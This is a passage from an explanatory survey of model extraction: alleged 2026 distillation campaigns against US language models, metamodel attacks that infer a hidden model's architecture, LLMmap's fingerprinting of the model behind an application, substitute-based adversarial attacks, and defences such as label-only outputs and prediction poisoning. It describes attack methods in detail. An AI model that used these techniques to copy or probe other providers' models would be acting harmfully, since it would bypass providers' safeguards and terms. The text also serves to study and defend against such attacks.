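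All of this is consistent with the 2023 finding. A few thousand examples can't contain all the facts in an encyclopedia, but they might teach a method to a student model that already has the knowledge to apply it. The experiment shows that imitation can affect more than style, because a student that had learned only the teacher's tone would gain nothing from the missing steps.

A teacher model can also help train a student by scoring the student's answers, without providing any solutions. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, the teacher acts as the reward model and scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's answers, whereas substitute training rewards a copy only for matching the target.

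### The allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two of the three campaigns it described involved reasoning traces, and one also used Claude to score answers.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Skills allegedly targeted |
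|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using and coordinating tools |

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating corporate law, but the post refers to Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on where customers may use Claude.

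Of the three companies, MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the alleged exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known, for less than 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than twice the roughly 87,000 examples in Gudibande and colleagues' general training set, from which LLaMA learned little beyond style. The number of exchanges alone is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek gained a lot. It could still have done so, because prompts chosen to extract reasoning or grades could be far more useful per exchange than casual conversations.

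If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 13 billion tokens, more than 80 times the largest amount tested in 2023. The alleged targets were also narrow skills, for which imitation was most effective in the 2023 experiments.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports similar complaints from OpenAI and Google that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces and now combined generated data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

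In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a stronger accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also linked some of the targeted models to particular products, alleging, for example, that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

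The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much effort the companies made but not of how well the distillation worked.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Even at $15 per million tokens, five billion tokens would have added only $75,000. Their criticism makes more sense if it refers to the research behind the US models, which DeepSeek would have benefited from without paying for.

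Anthropic and OpenAI both present distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop bioweapons. The 2023 experiments are partial evidence against this, since student models trained on ChatGPT's conversations became less toxic and learned to decline some requests. But those conversations included refusals, and a student model trained only on programming answers would have none to learn from. Less toxic language also does not prove that a model would refuse a dangerous request.

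On 12 October Anthropic reported that new defences had reduced the harvesting. Early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99% less data, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). A passage quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If that is the quantity Anthropic measured, the figure doesn't cover distillers who collect ordinary answers or use Claude for grading. It also depends on how well Anthropic recognises extraction, since the company can't count what it misses. A fall in harvested data needn't cause an equal fall in what rivals learn, particularly if they already hold millions of earlier exchanges.

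OpenAI instead measured the success rate of simulated attacks that tried to recover hidden reasoning. On average, these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer ones. The first figure suggests that attackers could often have recovered reasoning that OpenAI meant to hide.

### China's reply and the charge of hypocrisy

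China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September, the day after its release. A spokesperson said the accusation had no basis in evidence or law, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private commercial interests. It threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

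China's Foreign Ministry credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to an Associated Press article that Broadband Breakfast republished as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the AP's requests for comment. Z.ai also didn't immediately respond to Reuters in October, when Anthropic accused it of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model.

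The Commerce Ministry also accused the US of a double standard, because US developers have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the US company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account, but the licence determines whether a developer may train on their outputs. The example shows that US developers distil Chinese models, but not that they break the owner's terms by doing so.

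Another objection is that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. Computer Weekly points to 12 copyright cases against OpenAI and to Anthropic's agreement in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their use of other people's intellectual property differed from what they accused the Chinese companies of doing, and received no reply before publication.

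One possible answer draws on Anthropic's 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, in which it argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use, partly because it doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. A chatbot trained on Claude's answers competes directly with Claude, so by that reasoning the two cases differ. But the dispute over the books was also about how Anthropic obtained them, and its complaint against the Chinese companies concerns access it hadn't permitted. The objection weakens the accusing companies' claim to be defending a principle, but has no bearing on whether the alleged exchanges took place.

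### What outsiders can verify

The records of the exchanges belong to the US companies and the services that carried them. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence and, in some cases, with confirmation from other companies. Readers can check the outline of its reasoning in the published account, but not the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

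Outsiders can check the advisory's dates, and some don't fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5's answers for later versions of its models, but the agencies don't make that distinction. If this is an error, it doesn't disprove the wider allegation, but it makes the advisory less reliable on which data went into which model.

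Evidence that a company collected a model's answers doesn't show that its own released model benefited from them. The MiniMax case connects the two most directly. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax also allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release. This suggests that MiniMax valued the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved its model.

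News reports of the same Anthropic post on GLM-5.3 differ on whether Z.ai extracted capabilities from other models or only attempted to. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Z.ai had attempted to distil capabilities from Claude, while The Tribune published an agency report that Z.ai had extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models.

Similarities between models can't settle the matter either. A student model may pick up Claude's phrasing from answers that users have posted online, just as the imitation models of 2023 learned ChatGPT's style entirely from public conversations. Anyone can test what a Chinese model can do if its weights are open, but the weights contain no record of where each skill came from.

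The claims about the overall effect of extraction go well beyond this evidence. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but gave no measurement. An article in Just Security says China's apparent efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone", citing the US companies' disclosures. Even if every disclosure is accurate, they would not show whether extraction contributed a lot or a little.

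US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Gudibande and colleagues also thought a target's abilities roughly limit its imitators. But a copy can outperform its target, as one image classifier in the previous section did. A student that combines distilled data with its own research, or learns from grades instead of answers, is not limited to the teacher's level.

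Measuring distillation's contribution would require training the same starting model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. The second run should use the best alternative data the company could have obtained, because removing the distilled data without replacing it would make distillation look more valuable than it was. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, a model that had never queried the target agreed with it almost as often as the best copy did. OpenAI used a similar two-run comparison to study how cyber skills transfer, training students from one pretrained model with and without the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Only the developers of the disputed Chinese models have both the starting models and the full training data needed to run this comparison on them.

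## What can a metamodel infer about a hidden model?

Outputs can also reveal how the owner built a model. An attacker may want to know how many layers the model has, which algorithm trained it or how much data it learned from. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes architecture and hyperparameters in what extraction attacks infer. An attacker can find one hyperparameter, the regularisation strength, by solving equations, but most design choices don't appear in any formula the attacker could invert. A metamodel can instead learn to recognise the traces these choices leave in the outputs.

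When an attacker trains a metamodel, each training example is a whole model. Its features are the outputs it returns for a fixed set of queries, and its label is one of its attributes. In ordinary training, an example might be a photograph, with its pixels as the features and the object pictured as the label.

In this invented example, an attacker has trained six digit classifiers, three of them with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The attacker sends the same two images to all six and then to the target.

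| Model | Probability of "7" for image 1 | Probability of "3" for image 2 | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | no |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 | no |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.64 | no |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.78 | yes |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | yes |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.75 | yes |
| Target | 0.92 | 0.79 | ? |

The target's outputs resemble those of models 4 to 6, so the metamodel predicts that the owner used dropout. A person could spot this pattern by eye, but real metamodels search for patterns among about a thousand numbers.

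Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) used a precursor of this idea in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. They wanted to know whether a classifier's training data had some property, such as whether a speech recogniser had learned from speakers with a particular accent. They trained many classifiers on data with and without the property, then trained a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. But the tree's features came from inside the classifiers, so the attacker needed the complete program, not just its outputs. They also used strongly biased training sets, and acknowledged that the resulting classifiers would probably perform too badly to sell.

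### A collection of digit classifiers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to black-box access and to attributes of the model itself. It used MNIST's handwritten digits because a classifier for them takes only about five minutes to train.

The researchers trained 10,000 classifiers, all with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Within that design, they varied the architecture, the training procedure and the part of the data each classifier learned from. The settings they controlled directly allow 18,144 combinations. Training took 40 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 40 days.

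They then discarded every classifier with less than 98% accuracy, so that the collection would resemble models people use, leaving 8,582. They also grouped classifiers that differed only in their random starting point into ensembles, which answer jointly, raising the total to 11,282. They trained the metamodels on 5,000 of these models and used another 1,000 as targets.

### Three ways to question a model

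The researchers built three metamodels and named them kennen, the German for "to know".

The first, kennen-o, sends the same 100 digit images to every model. Each answer contains ten probabilities, so a model becomes a list of 1,000 numbers. A network with two hidden layers takes this list and predicts 12 attributes at once. Training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

average over models *f* of Σₐ *L*(*m*ₐ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*₁₀₀); θ), *y*ₐ)

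Here *m*ₐ is the prediction for attribute *a* and *y*ₐ is the true value, which the attacker knows because they built the model. *L* is the same loss that substitute training uses for labels. This method doesn't use the internal workings of the training models, so they could be decision trees or any other models whose outputs the attacker can write as numbers.

The second, kennen-i, trains an image instead of a network. For a single attribute, it searches for the image *x* that minimises

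average over models *f* of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

To detect max pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small square, the attacker looks for an image that classifiers with max pooling label "1" and those without it label "0". The attacker then sends that image to the target and infers from the returned digit whether it uses max pooling.

Suppose an image has one pixel with brightness *x*, and a classifier answers "1" when its score for "1" exceeds its score for "0". The score for "1" minus the score for "0" is 3*x* − 1 in the attacker's models with max pooling and *x* − 2 in those without it. At *x* = 0.2 the differences are −0.4 and −1.8, so all the models answer "0" and the attacker learns nothing. At *x* = 0.8 they are 1.4 and −1.2, so the attacker can tell from the answer whether the hidden model uses max pooling.

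To find such an image, the attacker must know how each pixel affects each training model's scores. These gradients are the slopes 3 and 1 in this example, and the attacker can calculate them easily because they own the training models. The target only labels the finished image, so black-box access is enough. But each image reveals only one attribute, and a digit classifier's ten labels can distinguish at most ten values of that attribute.

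The third metamodel, kennen-io, removes both restrictions by combining the other two. It minimises the same quantity as kennen-o, but adjusts the 100 images as well as the weights θ. The researchers first trained it like kennen-o, then alternated between improving the images and the network. Like kennen-i, it needs gradients from the attacker's models but only outputs from the target.

### What the outputs gave away

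The table shows each metamodel's accuracy in percent, with equal weight for each possible value of an attribute. Kennen-o and kennen-io used numerical outputs for 100 queries, while kennen-i used one query per attribute and received only the label.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance | kennen-o | kennen-i | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
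| Dropout | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Max pooling | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Filter width in pixels | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
| Number of parameters | eight size ranges | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
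| Training algorithm | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | all, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Part of the training data | seven subsets | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

The outputs carried information about the training algorithm and the batch size, even though neither is used once training ends. The metamodels performed worst at recognising ensembles. The single image of kennen-i worked best for inferring max pooling and filter width, which both affect how a network handles neighbouring pixels.

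The two results for training data are inconsistent, because the subset a model was trained on determines the amount of data. Even if kennen-o's errors about the subset were distributed in the least favorable way, inferring the amount from the predicted subset would have been right about 77% of the time. The metamodel predicted the amount separately and was right only 73.8% of the time, so the published figure understates what the outputs reveal.

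Kennen-o's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the output. It still averaged 69.7% when given a ranking of all ten digits instead of probabilities, but only 39.5%, barely above chance, when given just the top label. The targets were all at least 98% accurate, so they gave the same label to nearly every ordinary digit. The second most likely digit varied much more between models, and adding it greatly improved kennen-o's accuracy.

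Oh and colleagues write that 100 single-label outputs reveal a great deal about a model, based on a test in which kennen-o averaged 54.4% when the service returned only the least likely digit. Services don't normally return that label. An attacker who sees only the top label would do better with kennen-i, which uses images made to cause the models to disagree.

Kennen-o's accuracy levelled off at around 500 queries. Adding training models brought smaller and smaller gains, but accuracy was still rising at 5,000 models. The choice of ordinary digits as queries made little difference, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points between random selections. At each number of queries tested, kennen-io's optimised images beat all 100 random selections.

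### Targets unlike the training models

An attacker doesn't know in advance what the target will look like, so it may be a kind of model the metamodel wasn't trained on. To test this case, the researchers left certain kinds of model out of the metamodel's training and used only those as targets. They rescaled the results so that 0% means chance and 100% means the metamodel's accuracy on the kinds it was trained on.

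| Models in training | Targets | kennen-o | kennen-io |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 or 3 layers of each kind | 4 layers of each kind | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| SGD or Adam | RMSprop | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| SGD or Adam, batches of 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batches of 256 | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Two quarters of the data | The other two quarters | 83.5% | 89.3% |
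| A quarter of the data | Half or all of the data | 81.7% | 86.8% |

These scores exclude the attributes that differ between training and test. A metamodel trained only on networks with two or three convolutional layers cannot predict that a network has four, but it can still predict the other attributes fairly well.

However, all these targets recognised MNIST digits, and the attacker had the same digits. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested kennen without that advantage, which is more realistic because an owner's training data are usually secret. It trained kennen on classifiers of cartoons and tested it on classifiers of photographs and sketches, with the same seven kinds of object in all three. Kennen's accuracy fell from about 80% on cartoon classifiers to about 40% on the others, and chance was 39.8%.

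Their own method trains models on several kinds of data, such as cartoons and photographs, before attacking a model trained on sketches. A generator network condenses each model's outputs into 128 numbers. Discriminator networks learn to identify from these numbers which kind of data the model was trained on. The generator learns to make the discriminators fail, while a metamodel learns to predict the model's attributes from the same numbers. If this succeeds, the numbers retain information about a model's design but not about its training data. The attacker still needs the target's output probabilities and must know at least some of its classes.

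Across seven tests, three with pictures and four with digits, the method's average accuracy was between 48% and 57%. A version of kennen trained on the same mixed data averaged between 43% and 50%. Accuracy varied widely between attributes. For one of the digit collections, the method detected batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, with 91% accuracy. It identified the number of convolutional layers with between 38% and 44% accuracy in the seven tests, against 33% by chance.

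A method with an average accuracy of about 50% may still rarely identify a model's full architecture. For MNIST classifiers, the average was 53.5%. If errors on different attributes were independent, the method would get all seven architectural attributes right for only about 1.5% of those classifiers.

Li and colleagues report that an inferred architecture helps an attacker train a substitute. They used the MAZE attack, which generates its own images, to copy a digit classifier that was 86.43% accurate. The copy scored 68.46% with the target's architecture, 62.81% with the inferred one and 45.88% with a random one. The random architecture may simply be a bad one, so the gap doesn't show that resembling the target helped. A fairer comparison would use an architecture the attacker had chosen for its accuracy on digits. The experiment also covers only one target. Oliynyk and colleagues found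 that a good copy doesn't always need the target's architecture.

### ImageNet families and adversarial examples

Training thousands of ImageNet classifiers would have taken far too much compute, so Oh and colleagues used 19 public ones from five architecture families, and the metamodel only had to predict each one's family. In each trial, the researchers held back one classifier from every family and trained kennen-o on the other 14. It predicted the right family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance.

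The metamodel's training set included other networks from each target's family, and all 19 networks were trained on ImageNet. The test shows that families can be told apart under these conditions, but not that an attacker could identify a commercial classifier trained on private data.

The researchers then tested whether knowing the target's family makes adversarial examples more effective. They built the examples on public networks other than the target and counted how often the target misclassified them.

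| Target's family | Examples built on one network per family | Examples built on the target's family |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 70% | 64% |
| VGG | 93% | 96% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet | 75% | 87% |
| DenseNet | 80% | 90% |

On average, an attacker who didn't know the target's family fooled it 82.2% of the time. Using the metamodel's prediction of the family raised this to 85.7%, close to the 86.2% achieved when the family was known. The networks already misclassified about 30% of unaltered images, and examples built on the target itself always fooled it.

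The small average gain comes almost entirely from ResNet and DenseNet. For SqueezeNet, concentrating on the right family made the attack worse. The collection contained only two SqueezeNets, so excluding the target left the attacker with only one to build on.

### Naming the language model behind an application

Many chatbots and other applications run on another company's language model and don't reveal which one. An attacker who identifies an open model can download it and prepare an attack in private. If the model is closed, the attacker can still practise on the developer's own interface, out of sight of the application's owner. Identification is also useful to honest customers because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, someone who buys access through a reseller can't normally verify which model they are using.

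Asking the model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can give their own name, and most of those can give only the family, not the version. An application's hidden instructions can also supply a false name. Some models give another model's name because they were trained on its outputs. For example, SOLAR-10.7B gave its name as GPT-3, and OpenChat 3.5 as ChatGPT.

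LLMmap is a metamodel that predicts the exact version of the language model behind an application. The researchers looked for queries that different models answer differently but that any one model answers consistently, whatever instructions the application adds. They collected about 50 candidates and used a greedy search to choose eight that worked well together.

Several kinds of query proved useful. Questions about the model's maker or the date of its latest training data produce distinctive answers, even when false. Requests for dangerous help produce refusals whose wording varies between models. Questions with an uncontroversial moral or factual answer, such as whether climate change is real, produce long and stable replies. A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish shows which language a model replies in. Random strings of letters were weak queries by themselves but improved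 some combinations of queries.

A public embedding model converts each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small transformer with about 8 million parameters then combines the eight query-answer pairs and chooses among 42 model versions. To train it, the researchers simulated 75 applications for each version, varying the hidden instructions and the randomness of the answers. Some also added retrieved documents to the prompt or told the model to reason step by step. The test applications used instructions and settings that had not appeared in training.

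LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% of the time with three. Its lowest accuracy was about 85%, for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with Smaug, a model another company fine-tuned from it. The researchers simulated all the applications, so these figures don't include products in actual use.

New language models appear constantly, so a second version of LLMmap avoids retraining the metamodel for each one. It produces a signature of 384 numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. Adding a new model only requires adding its signature. This version was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on, and 81.2% of the time for models that were absent from its training but present in the database. A separate detector judged whether a model was missing from the database, with an accuracy of just over 82%.

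Tracing a modified model to its origin is harder than recognising an unchanged one. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test of whether LLMmap could match suspect models with the models they came from. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for 5 of 22 suspects and in the top three for 11. Its designers built it to recognise unchanged versions behind applications, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. However, high accuracy at that task is no evidence that LLMmap can settle a dispute over which model another developer started from.

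### Substitutes prepared before the attack

Despite its similar name, meta-learning is a kind of substitute training, whereas a metamodel predicts facts about a hidden model. In meta-learning, the attacker does most of the training on many other models before choosing a target, so that the substitute can adapt to the target after very few queries.

*Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) presents the Simulator Attack, a method for finding adversarial examples. It builds on an existing attack called Bandits, which alters an image step by step. At each step, Bandits sends the target a pair of slightly different images and uses the two outputs to estimate which change would bring the image closer to being misclassified. The Simulator Attack sends most of these pairs to a substitute model instead.

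To prepare the substitute for small colour photographs, the researchers ran Bandits against 14 known networks and recorded each attack as a sequence of 100 pairs. Training uses the sequences in two nested loops:

1. The substitute begins with weights θ and takes 12 training steps on the first 50 pairs from one network, which gives adapted weights θ′.
2. The attacker measures how well the substitute with weights θ′ predicts that network's answers to the last 50 pairs.
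3. After doing this for 30 sequences, the attacker adjusts θ, the starting point, so that the adapted substitutes would have made better predictions.

Suppose every network multiplies its input by 2 or by 4, and adaptation moves the substitute's multiplier halfway to the right value. A substitute that starts at 0 reaches 1 or 2, with errors of 1 and 2. One that starts at 3 reaches 2.5 or 3.5, with an error of 0.5 either way. The outer loop searches for starting points like 3, from which a little adaptation leaves only a small error. This training took 72 hours on one processor for each substitute and used no queries to the eventual target.

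During the attack, the first ten pairs go to the real target and the substitute adapts to the answers. After that, only one pair in five goes to the target, and the substitute adapts again each time. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 classifier, where every version succeeded on all the test images.

| Attack | Average queries per image | Most queries for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits alone | 151 | – |
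| With an untrained substitute | 105 | 1,470 |
| With an ordinarily trained substitute | 102 | 1,374 |
| With a meta-learned substitute | 92 | 834 |

Most of the saving came simply from sending queries to a substitute. Even a substitute that began with random weights saved 46 queries per image, and meta-learning saved only 10 more than ordinary training did. Meta-learning helped most with the hardest image, where it cut the number of queries by more than a third.

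The paper's abstract claims a reduction in queries of "several orders of magnitude" compared with Bandits, but its results section reports a reduction of up to half. The attack also succeeded slightly less often than Bandits in some harder tests. For example, when the researchers limited the change to each pixel, it succeeded on 96.5% of images, compared with 99.6% for Bandits. P-RGF, an existing attack that uses a ready-made substitute, averaged only 64 queries on the classifier in the table, although the Simulator Attack beat it on the other three CIFAR-10 targets under the same conditions.

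These counts are for a single image. The substitute adapts to variations on that image, so it learns how the target behaves only near it. Ma and colleagues tested how well the substitute predicts the target's answers to queries made during an attack, but didn't measure its accuracy or fidelity on a whole test set. Although they describe it as able to mimic any unknown target, their experiment doesn't show that a thief could get a useful classifier this way.

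### What a list of attributes is worth

A metamodel can recognise only the attributes and values that the attacker included in its training. One trained on networks that use ReLU, PReLU, ELU or tanh will assign one of these four to a network that uses GELU, a newer activation function. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues covered GELU and up to 11 convolutional layers by training on models with those features. The wider range of options also made the task harder. The method identified the number of convolutional layers 20.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

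Training the collection of models is the main computational burden. Forty GPU-days were enough for 10,000 classifiers because each took five minutes to train. If each took a day, the same number would take one GPU 27 years. Li and colleagues put the training time for 13,000 small image classifiers at about 45 GPU-days. But their method's accuracy hardly changed when they varied the number of training models between 1,000 and 5,000, so a much smaller collection might have worked as well. An attacker can also reuse a collection against any number of similar targets.

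Attackers can use models that other people have trained instead of training their own, as in the ImageNet test and LLMmap, but they then can't control which attributes vary. Two public models may differ in architecture, training data and size at once, so a metamodel can learn to tell them apart without learning which of these differences affected their outputs.

A metamodel that predicts each attribute well may still get at least one wrong for a given target. In the MNIST tests, kennen-io predicted six attributes (activation function, dropout, max pooling, filter width and the two layer counts) with between 80% and 99.5% accuracy each. If its errors were independent, it would predict all six correctly for only 53% of targets.

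A metamodel could in principle predict the weights themselves, but, as described earlier, different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, reordering the hidden neurons changes the list of weights but not the outputs. A metamodel trained to minimise the squared error would predict an average of the equivalent lists, which generally gives a different function. To avoid this, the attacker would first have to put the neurons of every network in the metamodel's training set into a standard order and scale. If the metamodel predicts only attributes, the attacker still has to train a substitute or solve for the parameters to get a working model.

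## What happens when the service reveals less or monitors queries?

All three families of attack depend on the answers a service gives its customers. A provider can make those answers less informative, or it can monitor queries and block customers who seem to be copying the model. Oliynyk and colleagues classify these defences as prevention and detection. Both approaches can harm honest customers, who may need the probabilities or have good reasons for sending unusual queries.

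### Removing the probabilities

If a service returns only labels, an attacker can't turn a probability into a score and write an equation. But the decision boundary of a two-class linear classifier reveals almost as much. In 2005, Lowd and Meek published a method for finding that boundary, and Tramèr and colleagues later tested the method on logistic regression.

The earlier classifier, with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, returns "yes" when the score is positive. It returns "yes" at (0, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0), so the boundary crosses the line segment between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and ten halvings locate it to within 0.001 of (−0.25, 0). The same search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) leads to (0, 0.5). The score is zero at both crossings, so −0.25*w*₁ + β = 0 and 0.5*w*₂ + β = 0, which gives *w*₁ = 4β and *w*₂ = −2β. These match the target's proportions,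 but the scale remains unknown, as with counterfactual explanations.

The method took 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving needs with probabilities. It also fails if the service converts inputs in a hidden step. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried retraining, which fits a copy to the returned labels. The adaptive version uses active learning to choose its queries. The third row of this table covers the same small networks as the equation-solving experiments, and the last covers support vector machines, classifiers that never return probabilities.

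| Target | Queries, labels only | Agreement | Queries with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 827 | over 99% | 41 |
| Multiclass regression | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 260 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 108,200 | 99.16% | 5,410 for over 99.9% |
| Support vector machine | 2,050 | over 99% | – |

Hiding the probabilities meant that attackers needed up to 100 times as many queries, but at Google's minimum price in 2016 that raised the cost of copying a multiclass model from 13 cents to $13. It protects decision trees more, because the path-finding attack relies on confidence values to tell leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to copy trees from labels alone, and they expected retraining to work poorly on trees. Label-only recovery has worked on small deep networks, as described earlier.

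Substitute training loses less when the service returns only labels. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) ran the *Knockoff Nets* attack with 50,000 queries against six classifiers. Using labels alone lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4 points on 200 bird species, the largest drop of the six. A single label probably leaves out more information when many classes look alike.

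Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found in *PRADA* that training a copy on the target's probabilities instead of its labels raised the copy's agreement with the target by at most three points. Probabilities made more difference when the copy was used to craft adversarial examples against the target. With 50 starting images per digit, those examples fooled the target 65% of the time if the copy had learned from probabilities, and 48% if it had learned from labels.

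Among the metamodel attacks, kennen-o's accuracy falls almost to chance when the service returns only labels, while kennen-i was designed for that setting. Interface restrictions introduced since 2024 have made a language model's hidden size much more expensive to estimate.

### Rounding and noise

A service can also round the probabilities it returns. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving for softmax models. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than retraining on labels. Most of the classification trees were more sensitive, because rounding their confidence values to three or four decimals made more leaves indistinguishable and severely weakened path-finding.

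Rounding does the most damage to equation-solving attacks on deep networks because they estimate slopes from nearly equal outputs, and even small rounding errors can ruin those estimates. Most substitute training doesn't use such estimates. Rounding a target probability from 0.696 to 0.70 hardly changes what the copy learns, and many of the errors cancel over thousands of images.

Random noise also spoils precise measurements, but enough noise to stop a substitute can make the service itself much less accurate. When Orekondy and his co-authors added enough noise to push a substitute's accuracy below 70%, the service's accuracy apparently fell to 56.4%. With differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, the service's accuracy apparently fell to 39%.

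Tramèr and colleagues had already explained that differential privacy is unsuited to preventing model stealing because it protects the training records rather than the model. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, but an attacker can still solve for those weights.

### Misleading probabilities

Prediction poisoning adds errors to the service's answers that are chosen to mislead a copy in training, rather than random ones. An honest customer only reads the answer, while a thief uses it to calculate the gradient for updating the copy's weights.

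Write **y** for the true probabilities and **ỹ** for the ones the service returns. The matrix **G** has one row per class, giving the direction that would raise the logarithm of the copy's probability for that class. Training on **ỹ** moves the copy along **G**ᵀ**ỹ**, and the defence chooses **ỹ** to maximise

‖ **G**ᵀ**ỹ**/‖**G**ᵀ**ỹ**‖ − **G**ᵀ**y**/‖**G**ᵀ**y**‖ ‖²

Both terms have length one, so this maximises the angle between the false gradient and the true one. The returned values must still be valid probabilities and stay within a distance ε of the true ones. The provider can't see the attacker's model, so it calculates **G** on a stand-in model. An untrained network with random weights worked best as the stand-in.

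The defence finds **ỹ** by considering answers that put all the probability on one class, picking the one that turns the gradient furthest, and mixing it into the true answer. Suppose that class is "rabbit" for the earlier photograph. The last column shows the sum of the absolute changes.

| Share of false answer | Cat | Dog | Fox | Rabbit | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0 |
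| 20% | 0.557 | 0.205 | 0.028 | 0.210 | 0.395 |
| 50% | 0.348 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.507 | 0.987 |

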